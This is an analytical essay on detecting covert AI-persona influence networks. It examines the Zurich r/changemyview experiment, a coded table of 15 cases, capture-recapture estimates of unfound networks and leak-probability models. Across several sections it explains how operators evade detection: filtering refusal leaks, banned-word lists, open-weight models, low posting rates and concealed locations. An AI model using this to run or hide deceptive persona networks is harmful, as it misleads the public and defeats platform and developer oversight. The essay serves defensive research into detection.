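In the draft, the researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. They took this as a hint that AI-powered botnets could blend into online communities, and cited Yang and Menczer's study of fox8 on such botnets. They introduced the point with "incidentally", as they hadn't set out to test it, and they don't explain how they looked for concerns.

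A rule barred members from voicing some of those concerns in public, or at least they had reason to think so. The moderators expected readers to ask how they could comment about fake AI accounts without violating Rule 3, and opened their announcement with an answer. They wrote that the rule did not prevent anyone from discussing the accounts in that post, and headed the passage as a clarification "for this Post Only". The announcement doesn't quote the rule, but members would hardly have needed an exemption if they had always been free to call somebody a bot, and moderators may have removed accusations that people did make.

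A suspicious member could still have reported a comment privately, because another of the forum's rules strictly banned undisclosed AI text. The researchers would not normally have known about such reports, since Reddit doesn't show them to the person reported. The moderators would have seen them, but they mentioned none in their announcement and said they had learned of the experiment from the researchers. Their account is better evidence that few people complained than the researchers' own remark, though it doesn't rule out a few reports that moderators handled without connecting them.

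The experiment also gave readers little to notice. In a statement reported by Ho, the researchers said the 13 accounts that stayed visible made 10 to 15 posts a day. That must be their combined total, because if each account had posted that often, they would have produced nearly 20,000 comments. The forum averaged about 7,000 posts a day, so only about one in 560 came from the experiment. A regular reader could easily have gone weeks without seeing two comments by the same account.

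The accounts also behaved differently from most of the networks investigators have caught. They didn't repost each other, promote a website or press a single client's opinion. Their topics ranged from pit bulls to the housing crisis, and the side they took depended on the post they were answering. An analyst looking for shared links or a shared cause would have found almost nothing to connect them. The experiment is reasonable evidence that individual AI comments can pass as human, but poor evidence that comments from forty fake residents with the same complaint would pass too.

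As a group, the comments looked unusual. Jaidka and Ahmed found that three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research, and almost two-thirds appealed to personal experience. In earlier studies of the forum, most human replies made no claim to authority of either kind. The models also disagreed with the other person in 93% of comments, far more often than people did in those studies, though the forum's rule that direct replies must challenge the post may explain part of that. Jaidka and Ahmed have not yet compared the models with the people who replied in the same discussions.

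One comment with a citation and a personal story is unremarkable, and on this forum it is close to ideal. The pattern appears only when somebody compares an account's comments, and no reader had a reason to do that before the disclosure. The comments had a median length of 226 words, much longer than a tweet, so a text detector would have had more text to analyze than in most of the cases above. The Atlantic's reporter, who already knew what the comments were, read dozens of them and found most "reasonable and genuine enough".

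### The 21 accounts that readers could not see

Reddit's software detected many of the accounts. The researchers said that they started with 34 and that Reddit shadowbanned 21 within the first two weeks. Only the operators could see what a shadowbanned account posted, so for most of the accounts, the lack of complaints from readers is very weak evidence that the personas fooled them.

The figure of 21 comes from the researchers, and the moderators' announcement partly confirms it. The moderators listed 13 accounts as still active, which matches 34 minus 21, and said that Reddit had removed others for violating its terms of service. They didn't say how many or use the word "shadowban". Reddit's statements are also consistent with the figure. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote that the company had been "able to detect many of these fake accounts", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly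 experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* later quoted a spokesperson as saying that Reddit had identified most of them before the disclosure.

Lee also wrote that Reddit had not known about the experiment. That can be true even though its filters blocked 21 of the accounts, because a filter can block an account as spam without anybody at the company learning that it is one of 34 or that a university is behind it. If Reddit had connected the 21 accounts to one operator, it would presumably have looked for the other 13, which stayed active for months.

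Neither Reddit nor the researchers have said what triggered the filters. The timing makes the writing an unlikely cause. As far as the draft describes, the same process wrote for all 34 accounts, so a filter that detected its style should have kept catching the others through the winter. Bans in the first two weeks fit better with how the researchers opened or began to use the accounts, such as a shared network address or new accounts immediately posting long comments. The researchers may also have changed their methods after the early bans, and that may be why the remaining accounts lasted.

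The case seems to favour platform signals over readers' judgement. Reddit's automatic checks stopped 62% of the accounts early, without anyone complaining. They missed the other 38%, which went on to build a good reputation in a large and attentive forum.

### Whether the deception was necessary

The researchers argued that people respond differently when they know somebody is trying to persuade them, so a study that asks for consent can't measure what a malicious operator could achieve. Earlier studies had mostly used paid volunteers in artificial settings. The researchers also thought the risk was low because visitors to r/changemyview ask for arguments against their views, a person had checked each comment, and anybody with bad intentions could already do the same thing on a larger scale.

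The moderators replied that people came to the forum to talk to other people, and that nobody had asked to be experimented on. They also disputed that the results were new, since OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, one moderator said that the accounts had broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation, and that the forum gladly helped researchers who asked first, although the moderators would have said no to this experiment.

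Newer work has weakened the argument that the experiment had to be run without consent. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people who had agreed to take part held written conversations with a human or an AI, without being told which. The AI was more persuasive. So people can consent to a study and still not know whom they are talking to. These participants did know they were in a study, however, which the Zurich researchers wanted to avoid.

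The researchers' argument for secrecy is strongest for a question they treated as incidental, whether a forum would notice AI personas, because nobody can test that after warning all its members to expect them. But the researchers could have told the moderators and Reddit while keeping members unaware. With the moderators' agreement, they could have counted private complaints and accusations that moderators had removed, and Reddit could have recorded why its filters reacted. Because they kept the experiment secret from both, they lacked the data needed to support their claim that nobody noticed.

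The claim of low risk also has problems. The researchers said in a Reddit comment that none of the AI comments advocated harmful positions. But The Decoder found one account arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, so either the reviewer missed that comment or the review was less strict than it sounded. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, wrote on Bluesky that deceiving and manipulating people in online communities without their consent is not "low risk". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried more about the forum itself, and asked whether it could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were arguing with people.

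Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that he felt violated by the experiment. He also thought the researchers meant well and were right about the danger.

### What the university had approved

The researchers told the moderators, and wrote in the draft, that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But according to the university, the committee reviewed a project of four studies in 2024 on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, and called the one involving chatbots in online forums "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers did not follow its advice on informing participants or complying with the rules. The committee's advice isn't binding, so they could go ahead without following it.

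The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the committee had authorised to personalised arguments and fine-tuned models without going back to the committee.

Before the moderators' announcement, the university had formally warned the principal investigator. But it also told the moderators that the project had yielded important insights, that the risks were minimal, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It had no legal power to stop publication. Within days of the announcement, the university said that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. It also said that the committee would review such projects more strictly and consult online communities in advance. The researchers apologised in full and said they had permanently stopped using the data. One of them told a colleague, in a message quoted by The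 Atlantic, that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

Reddit banned the remaining accounts and removed their comments. Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers, but did not say what they were. Reddit told Research Live that it had since refined its automated tools for catching similar accounts. As of 2026, it asks users to prove they are human only if it already suspects they are not, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026).

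Reddit also allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments, which let Jaidka and Ahmed study them in 2026. The archive doesn't record which model or condition produced each comment, so other researchers can examine what the personas wrote but can't recheck the persuasion figures for the three conditions.

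## Which signal came first in each case

The first lead in the r/changemyview experiment is clear because the operators supplied it themselves. Investigators of other persona networks usually disclose less, but some say how their inquiry began.

### What investigators have disclosed

The best source is OpenAI's October 2024 report, which briefly gives each case's origin under its title. Of the eight cases of influence, spam and abusive reporting, four came from "internal investigation": Bet Bot; Corrupt Comment; A2Z, a network of about 150 fake accounts that often praised Azerbaijan; and a group that drafted complaints against independent Vietnamese media. The other four came from outside sources, including Clemson University research that led OpenAI to the Rwandan network and public reporting that led it to the hisvault.eth hoax, which involved a fake leak.

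The third outside lead was a Meta threat report on a Russian operation that used false news sites. OpenAI began investigating after it reviewed the indicators Meta had published, according to *Operation "Stop News"* (2024). The fourth was a Microsoft report on websites it attributed to an Iranian operation, Storm-2035. OpenAI found ChatGPT users writing articles for those sites, and the same users were also generating comments for more than a dozen personas on X and one on Instagram. OpenAI shared its findings with other companies, and Meta then linked the Instagram account to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland, a connection nobody had made publicly before.

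"Internal investigation" could mean that a classifier flagged a user or that an analyst followed a connection from another case. Three of the four internal cases involved OpenAI's API, which connects a model directly to an operator's software, while most of the outside leads pointed to ChatGPT accounts. Automated use may be easier for OpenAI to notice, but eight cases are too few to tell.

Anthropic also reported that seven of its nine influence cases of September 2026 came from its own detection or investigations and two from tips. Across the two reports, the companies found 11 of the 17 cases internally and six through outsiders. Neither company's cases are a random sample, and OpenAI chose its cases to illustrate a variety of activity.

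OpenAI's later reports are less systematic. In February 2026, OpenAI gave the origin of only one of its four influence cases, No Bell. In August it wrote that the Burke Institute case began as an investigation into AI-generated social media posts, but did not explain what had drawn its attention to them. OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025) is more specific, naming the bulk generation of posts as the behaviour OpenAI detected.

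Chance may also play a part. In October 2025, OpenAI described a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers. One reached an OpenAI investigator. Anyone who accepted the invitation to a WhatsApp group would have found half a dozen accounts discussing investments, one posing as the expert and the rest as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. OpenAI doesn't say whether the investigator's text started the investigation or arrived while it was under way.

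### Coding three cases

The table below covers 15 cases, with one investigation per row. Where several groups investigated the same network, the row follows the AI developer's investigation. A signal counts as the first lead only if the investigators indicate that they started from it; being mentioned first in their report is not enough.

Fox8 is the easiest case to classify. Yang and Menczer began by searching for a refusal phrase, so leaked text came first. The refusals also confirmed that the accounts used a language model. Shared links and uniform behaviour, both platform signals, connected the accounts to each other. Nobody has named the operator.

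The first lead in No Bell was a tip from Meta, but it can't be coded with certainty as a platform signal. Meta runs the platform and probably noticed something about the accounts, but it could also have acted on a complaint from a reader or a message from another company. OpenAI's records showed that a model had been used. Those records, together with the Pages' public details and Meta's removal of the network, tied the Pages to one campaign. The attribution is only that the campaign likely originated in Russia.

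The first column lists Bad Grammar's first lead as "not stated" because OpenAI doesn't say, in its report or its summary of the report, what started the investigation. This is the case most likely to be misclassified as "leaked text", since the network posted refusal messages on Telegram, as fox8 had done on Twitter. OpenAI called the network previously unreported, so a published report is unlikely to have been the first lead, but a private tip, a classifier and a refusal on Telegram are all possible.

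### Fifteen cases

| Case | Investigator | First lead | Confirmation of model use | Confirmation that the accounts belong together | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox8, 2023 | Academics | Leaked text | Leaked text | Platform signals | None |
| Bad Grammar, 2024 | AI developer | Not stated | Developer records, leaked text | Developer records | Individuals from Russia |
| Zero Zeno, 2024 | AI developer | Not stated | Developer records | Developer records, platform signals | STOIC, an Israeli firm |
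| Rwandan election network, 2024 | AI developer | Clemson University's report | Developer records, leaked text | Developer records, leaked text, platform signals | Individuals in Rwanda |
| Corrupt Comment, 2024 | AI developer | Developer records | Developer records | Developer records, platform signals | Not stated |
| Meliorator bot farm, 2024 | Government | Tip from another US agency | Unclear | Platform signals | People at RT |
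| Ghanaian election network, 2024 | News analysts | Platform signals | Text detector | Platform signals | None |
| r/changemyview, 2025 | Forum moderators | Operators' disclosure | Operators' disclosure | Operators' disclosure | University of Zurich |
| Service with over 100 personas, 2025 | AI developer | Not stated | Developer records | Developer records | Operator not named |
| Sneer Review, 2025 | AI developer | Developer records | Developer records | Developer records, platform signals | China, institution unclear |
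| No Bell, 2026 | AI developer | Tip from Meta | Developer records | Developer records, platform signals | Likely Russia |
| Fish Food, 2026 | AI developer | Not stated | Developer records | Developer records, for a common source only | Rybar |
| Campaign against Takaichi, 2026 | AI developer | Not stated | None from OpenAI's models | Developer records, platform signals | Person associated with Chinese law enforcement |
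| Tech and Tariffs, 2026 | AI developer | Not stated | Developer records | Developer records, platform signals | Likely China, institution unclear |
| Iranian Instagram network, 2026 | Platform | Platform signals | AI-generated portraits | Platform signals | Iran |

Two of the entries under "first lead" involve some judgement. The lead on Corrupt Comment came from an internal investigation, which most likely began with OpenAI's own data. In Ghana, NewsGuard's researchers noticed the style of the posts as well as their timing, so wording contributed to the lead listed in the table as a platform signal.

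The Takaichi row has no confirmed model use because none of the posts OpenAI found appeared to come from its models. Another company's model may have contributed. One Pixiv account posted five cartoons with the campaign's hashtag, and the site listed four as AI-generated.

### The count

A case can have several kinds of confirmation, so the last two columns add up to more than 15.

| Kind of evidence | First lead | Confirmation of model use | Confirmation that the accounts belong together |
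|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked text | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Platform signals | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Developer records | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Text detector | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tip or published report | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Operators' disclosure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI-generated portraits | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Not stated, unclear or none | 6 | 2 | 0 |

In the largest group of cases, the first lead is not stated. Where it is stated, it is most often a tip or published report, but in only three cases. Developer records confirm the use of a model in nine cases and platform signals help connect the accounts in 11, but each was the stated first lead in only two.

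The six unknown cases could change the ranking. Developer records would lead with eight cases if all six began with an alert in the developer's own systems, and tips would lead with nine if all six began with tips. Zero Zeno may well have begun with a tip, since outside researchers had described the network in February and March 2024, before OpenAI published its report. OpenAI credits their work but doesn't say that its own investigation started with it.

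Knowing that a case began with a tip doesn't identify the first signal either, because somebody had to notice the network before passing it on. It isn't clear what Meta first saw in No Bell, what drew Clemson's researchers to the Rwandan accounts, or how the unnamed agency learned about the two RT employees. Including the six unknown cases, the original clue is missing from the public record in nine of the 15.

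The count is more informative about leaked text. Of those nine cases, only Bad Grammar and the Rwandan network are known to have posted any. Even if a leak first exposed both, leaked text would have come first in three of the 15 cases. Adding other networks to the table, such as the 686 pro-Trump accounts whose operator posted his instructions by mistake, could raise the figure, but leaks would still be far from the usual starting point.

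Text detectors appear in the table only once, as confirmation in the Ghanaian case.

### How one case can support two answers

The Rwandan case offers evidence for operator error, developer records and posting patterns as signals that can expose a network. Clemson's researchers used leaked instructions to track other members, and OpenAI found the ChatGPT users behind the tweets. On X, some accounts posted hundreds of tweets an hour, and many accounts sometimes posted the same tweet.

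All three would be describing real evidence from different stages. Clemson's report came before OpenAI's investigation, so the developer records did not give OpenAI its first lead. The leaks came to light earlier, but they may not have prompted Clemson's research. The repeated tweets are good evidence that the accounts were connected, no matter when someone first noticed the repetition.

The same confusion could arise over Tech and Tariffs. OpenAI identified some accounts from its records, and X apparently suspended some on its own. Neither company has disclosed what it noticed first.

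Which signal usually comes first affects where money is best spent. If developer records usually provide the first lead, AI developers should improve the systems that monitor their users. If the records mostly confirm what somebody else has noticed, it may be more useful to pay outside researchers and make it easy for them to report suspicious accounts. The nine confirmations in the table don't show which policy is better.

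### Who was looking

AI developers carried out ten of the 15 investigations, including nine by OpenAI. The developers' records confirmed the use of a model in nine of those ten cases and in none of the other five. This is to be expected, since outsiders can't search the records and a developer would naturally check them first to see whether its model wrote a post.

Yang and Menczer had no access to OpenAI's records, so they relied on the ChatGPT output that fox8 posted by mistake. If OpenAI had published its own investigation of the same botnet, the row might have listed exact matches, the operator's prompts and perhaps a country. Likewise, an outsider studying Fish Food would have seen six opinions on six X accounts, with no refusal to search for and no sign that they came from one prompt.

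Fox8 is the only case in the table where academics provided the main evidence, and they also gave the clearest account of how their investigation began. A table with more academic studies might therefore contain more leaked text and fewer blanks. Including more of Meta's cases would add platform signals, but not necessarily first leads, because Meta often doesn't say how it found a network.

The attributions also depend on which company investigated. Anthropic did not name the operator behind the service it reported, which had over 100 personas. After reading Anthropic's report, OpenAI linked the service to the same actor as A2Z, which it had banned in 2024 and described as originating in the United States.

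## How many networks were never found

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have found the operator of A2Z independently. Repeat finds like this give a rough idea of how many operators nobody has found, since the more often investigators find the same ones, the fewer others there probably are.

This section counts a network as found if somebody publicly linked its accounts to one another. That excludes networks that platforms removed without an announcement, and any whose accounts they deleted one by one as spam without realising that they belonged together.

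### The argument from selection

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer call fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg" because the operators of other such bots "may not be as careless". Menczer still held this view in 2026, when he wrote in *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* that a better programmer can filter out leaked text or use an open-weight model modified to remove its ethical limits.

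Yang and Menczer searched for leaked text, so every account they counted had posted some. Their results could not include operators who never leaked any, and don't show how many of those there were. Other methods also limit which operators can be found, though less strictly. An AI developer, for example, finds operators who use its own models.

The known cases include only networks that were exposed, so they are a poor guide to how operators usually behave. That bias doesn't show how many other networks there are. Some careful operators are caught. Alethea found a network with one apparent leak in about 35,000 posts, and Meta caught the Iranian Instagram network even though its operators hid their location. But at least one network escaped notice while it was running. The AI personas on r/changemyview went unexposed for months, until the researchers behind them confessed.

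Menczer adds that researchers no longer have the platform data they need to detect such networks. If academics find fewer botnets like fox8 from now on, that will be weak evidence that fewer exist.

### Whether a large audience leads to exposure

The opposing argument is that an operator can't reach many people without attracting scrutiny, because any reader might look up Dr Godsin's doctorate or ask why ten residents complained about the port within an hour. If so, most undiscovered networks have reached very few people.

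*When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) provides a partial test. Elmas analysed the logs of Botometer, the Twitter account-scoring tool that Yang and Menczer tried on fox8. After he removed bulk queries, over a million checks by members of the public remained, made between September 2020 and June 2023. The accounts people checked had a median of 591 followers, compared with 154 for a sample of other accounts that were tweeting. Accounts checked more than once had a median of 2,608.

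The suspicion also had some basis. Elmas counted 1,859 occasions on which at least five people checked the same account on the same day, involving 801 accounts in total. By August 2026, Twitter, now X, had suspended 22.3% of those accounts, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts.

Popular accounts attract more checks, though perhaps only because more people come across them. But an operator can spread a large audience over many small accounts. Fox8's accounts had an average of 74 followers each, which would not have made them stand out. Together they had about 84,000 followers, counting people once for each account they followed, and nearly a fifth of those were other fox8 accounts. People sometimes check small accounts too. Over four days in January 2023, groups of five to 15 people checked each of 212 accounts, most of which were obscure and had automatically generated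 names.

The scrutiny was also uneven across languages. Japanese accounted for 18.6% of the tweets in Elmas's sample of the platform, but only 1.4% of the accounts checked with Botometer tweeted mainly in Japanese. Botometer had an English interface, so Japanese users who suspected an account may have looked elsewhere. Still, a Japanese network probably drew fewer checks than an English one with an audience of the same size.

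Even an account that someone checks can go undetected. Botometer rated almost all the fox8 bots as human, so anyone who had used it to check one would probably have been reassured.

Most of the exposed networks in OpenAI's reports had very little reach, which doesn't fit well with the argument that large audiences are what expose networks. AI developers can find a network from its prompts before it has any readers. The argument is most convincing for a single account with a large English-speaking audience, weaker for a network of many small accounts, and weaker still for personas that work through private messages.

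### Estimating the total from repeat finds

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. They then make a second catch and see what share of it carries a mark. This is called capture-recapture. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ networks, with m in common, the total is about

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

The second search found m of the n₁ networks on the first list, a share of m / n₁. If it found the same share of all N networks, then its total, n₂, is N × m / n₁, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

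Suppose an AI developer finds 20 networks and a platform finds 15, with three on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 3, or 100. The two companies have found 32 different networks between them, which leaves an estimated 68 unfound. Because the lists share so few networks, one match more or less changes the total greatly. Two matches would give 150, and four would give 75. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* warns that patient lists with little overlap produce unreliable estimates for this reason.

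Now suppose the developer tells the platform about five networks the platform had missed. The platform's list grows to 20, and eight networks are on both lists. The estimated total falls to 20 × 20 / 8, or 50. The companies still know of the same 32 networks, but sharing five of them has reduced the estimated number not found from 68 to 18.

*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) calls such cases "precaptured". It is as if the ecologists had kept some fish from the first catch and counted them again in the second. The paper uses three lists of problem drug users in England. Police had arrested 9,831 of these people for possession, 37,888 were on probation, and 2,217 were in both groups. The formula gives a total of about 168,000 from the two groups, but the three lists together already contain 192,551 people. Courts put some of those arrested on probation, and people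 who commit one crime are more likely to commit another, so the two groups overlap far more than they would if they were independent.

Statisticians can adjust for such connections only if they know what the connections are. Jones and colleagues fitted four models that matched the drug data perfectly, and the resulting totals ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. They recommend working out how each list gets its names before choosing a model. For persona networks, an analyst would need to know which cases began with a tip. Meta told OpenAI about No Bell, and OpenAI gave Meta information about the Burke Institute, so the two companies didn't find either network independently. In many other cases, the first lead isn't in the published reports.

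Searchers who look in different places cause the opposite error. If one company mostly investigates English-language accounts on X and another mostly investigates African Facebook Pages, they will find few of the same networks, and the estimate will be too high.

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* lists further conditions that are hard to meet here. The population must not change during the search, but operators start and abandon networks all the time. Both lists must use the same definition. Analysts must also recognise every case that is on both lists, but companies give the same operation different names, or none. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI could easily have matched Anthropic's unnamed service to A2Z.

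Even a well-made capture-recapture estimate would cover only networks that both searches had some chance of finding. An operator who runs an open-weight model on his own machines can't appear on the model developer's list of users. The method therefore doesn't overcome the selection problem that Yang and Menczer raise.

### What fox8's repeated leaks imply

We can apply the same reasoning within a single network by using repeated leaks instead of repeat finds. The calculation below uses Yang and Menczer's totals only as an illustration, and they made no such estimate in their study.

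They counted 1,205 leaked tweets from 1,140 accounts, an average of 1.06 per account. Suppose that leaks occurred at random, that every member of the botnet was equally likely to leak, and that all the leaks were among the tweets the researchers collected. Let λ be the average number of leaks per member, including members that never leaked. The share of members with at least one leak is then 1 − e^−λ, and

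mean among leakers = λ / (1 − e^−λ)

A mean of 1.06 gives a λ of about 0.11, which would mean that only about 11% of members leaked at all and that the botnet had around 10,800 accounts.

This result depends heavily on how many accounts had really leaked. Yang and Menczer's search also picked up retweets, so some of the 1,140 accounts may have only repeated another account's leak.

| Accounts with a leak of their own | Leaks per leaking account | Share of members that leaked | Implied size of the botnet |
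|---|---|---|---|
| 1,140 | 1.06 | 11% | 10,800 |
| 1,000 | 1.21 | 32% | 3,100 |
| 900 | 1.34 | 46% | 2,000 |

With about 745 leaking accounts, the implied size would be roughly 1,140, leaving no uncounted members.

The follower figures provide a rough check. An average fox8 account had 13.7 followers among the 1,140 counted members. If those members were a random 11% of the botnet, the account should have had nearly 130 followers across the whole botnet, but it had only 74 followers in total. Even if all 74 were bots, the botnet would have had no more than about 6,200 accounts. So the largest estimate in the table is too high, unless the counted members followed one another much more than they followed the rest.

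The leaks probably weren't random. Yang and Menczer traced 81.3% of them to requests for harmful or negative content. If the operator's program made such requests for some accounts more often than for others, those accounts would have leaked repeatedly while others never did, and the formula would underestimate how many never leaked. If Twitter suspended accounts soon after their first leak, the formula would overestimate that number. The figures make uncounted members plausible, but they can't establish how many there were.

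### Tests with a known number of fake accounts

Researchers who run their own fake accounts know how many there are, so they can measure what share others detect. If investigators found the same share of real networks, dividing the number of known networks by that share would give an estimate of the total. Thirty known networks would imply a total of 40 if investigators find 75% of them, but 600 if they find 5%.

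*LLMs Among Us* (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, 2024) describes a test at the University of Notre Dame on a private server running Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. The researchers gave ten personas to each of three models, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, making 30 bots. The test ran in three four-day rounds, each with a different model, according to the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*. The human participants knew that some accounts were bots but not how many. When asked afterwards which accounts were bots, they were right 42% of the time. The choice of persona affected their answers much more than the choice of model.

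Participants did slightly worse than chance, but the study's design made the task unusually hard. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), a follow-up study, explains that the 36 human participants also had to play personas, with instructions written like the bots' prompts. Some real people may therefore have sounded artificial. The bots also wrote 2,566 of the 3,025 responses (85%), so participants had little human conversation to compare them with.

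People seem to do somewhat better when they compare whole discussions. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which used real Reddit data but was not a field study, participants failed to identify the human conversation 39% of the time. Many said the AI conversations were too polite and contained no slang or swearing. Longer conversations were not significantly easier to judge.

Both studies asked people to look for AI, whereas *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether eight live platforms would act against bots without being alerted. The researchers set up accounts by hand, let a program log in and post, and watched for any response between 10 June and 31 July 2024. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts before a fourth posted and stayed up. X, Reddit, Mastodon, TikTok and LinkedIn took no action. According to the abstract, all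 the platforms failed to detect the bots, but Facebook and Instagram suspended six of the eight accounts on their platforms, which is a fairly high detection rate. The researchers suspect that frequent logins triggered the suspensions.

For ethical reasons, the bots posted little beyond the word "test" and did not interact with anyone. The results therefore can't show whether a platform would recognise AI-written arguments or connect forty residents. On Reddit, the only post was in a private forum that the researchers had created.

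A much larger test used fake accounts that were for sale, though not AI personas in particular. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, bought likes and other engagement on seven platforms. PPC Land's *cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* reports that more than 30,000 accounts supplied the engagement for about €252. Four weeks later, most of the accounts were still active on most platforms. The Russian network VKontakte, however, had removed 96% of those the researchers identified, so a platform can evidently catch cheap fakes in large numbers.

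Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran more AI personas on X than any of these tests did. They deployed 1,120 accounts between 5 and 28 November 2024, and a model chose which posts each one liked and which authors it followed. The accounts saw more than 200,000 posts, an average of about 180 each, so X evidently let many of them browse for some time. But the researchers were measuring X's recommendations, not its defences, and the accounts wrote nothing that other users could have questioned.

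Detection rates for single accounts can't simply be applied to networks. If a platform deleted thirty of the forty accounts opposing the port as spam, it would have caught 75% of them without discovering the firm that ran them. To measure how many networks go undetected, researchers would need to run several complete ones with a platform's permission but without its investigators' knowledge, and count how many were traced to a single operator.

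## Whether the same signals still work when operators change their tools

Field tests on live platforms have mostly used simple accounts that posted little. Evidence on how well the signals work when operators use newer tools comes mainly from AI developers' reports, two simulations, and what happened when X began to show where accounts are based.

### Leaked text and the number of posts

Each post that a script publishes unchecked is another chance to leak. If every post has a probability p of containing leaked text, and one leak doesn't make another more likely, the chance of at least one leak in n posts is

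1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The fox8 accounts had published about 170,000 posts. At one leak per 100,000 posts, a network of that size would have about an 82% chance (1 − 0.99999^170,000) of leaking at least once. Fox8's actual rate was more than 700 times that.

| Posts published | One leak per 35,000 | One leak per 100,000 | One leak per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 (forty personas, one post a month for a year) | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
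| 35,000 | 63% | 30% | 3% |
| 170,000 | 99% | 82% | 16% |
| 650,000 (the Rwandan network) | Over 99% | Over 99% | 48% |

Alethea observed the first rate in the 2025 network it studied, though that figure depends on a single apparent leak. Marge Pelletier's employers would probably avoid exposure at any of these rates if their personas posted once a month. The risk is mainly to operators who post heavily.

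These are the chances that a leak exists, not that somebody finds it. If readers notice only one leak in ten, the last column gives the chance that an operator who leaks once per 100,000 posts is noticed. A simple filter that stops nine leaks in ten has the same effect. Leaks also tend to come in groups, because one fault in a script can spoil a whole batch. If they came ten at a time at the same average rate, the chance that a network with 170,000 posts leaked at all would fall from 82% to 16%.

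Some operators now check their output more carefully. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes operators who kept lists of banned words in their AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of tasks. The Russian-speaking operator who supplied a radio station in the Central African Republic told Claude to drop its formatting habits. These measures mainly hide a model's style, but a list of banned words could also catch a refusal.

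Models that refuse less also lower the rate, but they don't bring it to zero. The operator of the 686 pro-Trump accounts switched to Dolphin, a model that seldom refuses, and his software then posted Dolphin's notes about its instructions.

### Operators who use several models

That switch in 2024 is also the best-documented case of an operator moving to an open-weight model. OpenAI could not have seen Dolphin generate the tweets, but anyone on X could still read the leaks.

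Since then, more operators have combined models. GigaLaw's *Report Says Chinese, Russian Hackers Using ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025) summarises an OpenAI report on users linked to China and Russia who used ChatGPT alongside other models for phishing and covert influence operations. The No Bell user also switched between ChatGPT and Gemini, so neither developer had the whole record.

The evidence that operators run models on their own machines is weaker. The user who wrote reports on "cyber special operations" claimed that teams in one Chinese province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two open-weight language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. Even if the claim is true, the teams may not have used the models regularly or to write posts. The reports listed monitoring, profiling and translation as uses for AI, as well as writing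 posts.

Even with such models available, some Chinese operators still use American ones. The two groups in OpenAI's June 2026 report used ChatGPT for posts attacking American AI and technology policy, even though they needed VPNs to reach it. OpenAI says it can't determine why. They may have preferred ChatGPT's English or not expected anyone to check how they used it.

An operator who writes posts with a local model can also become visible to a developer again by using its models for another task, as the "cyber special operations" user did by asking ChatGPT to edit reports. Investigators can then use public clues, such as a rare hashtag or accounts' creation dates, to find posts that the developer's models did not write. If an operator does everything locally, investigators don't have this starting point.

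More elaborate tools can also add to a developer's records. Anthropic found that operators increasingly put their instructions in permanent files instead of typing individual prompts, and reused some of these files almost word for word in hundreds of sessions. Because the instructions were set centrally, the people producing the posts never needed to know one another. A developer could still connect their sessions through the shared file if they all used that developer's model.

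Even the operator may not know which model is writing a network's posts. Anthropic found fraudulent resellers who offered cheap access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. An operator who bought access from one of them would believe that Claude was writing the posts, but Anthropic would have no record of the prompts.

### Ten agents and a hashtag

Platform signals don't depend on which company's model an operator uses, but models that also decide what to like and repost could change how the accounts behave. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues tested this in a simulated network similar to X in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025). Fifty agents, all using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, could post, comment, repost and follow one another over 50 rounds. Ten had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based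 on real Twitter users from the 2020 American election, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

The researchers ran the campaign agents three times under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which another agent combined into a shared strategy.

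| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Shared strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that went to each other | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not applicable |
| Similarity in the meaning of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

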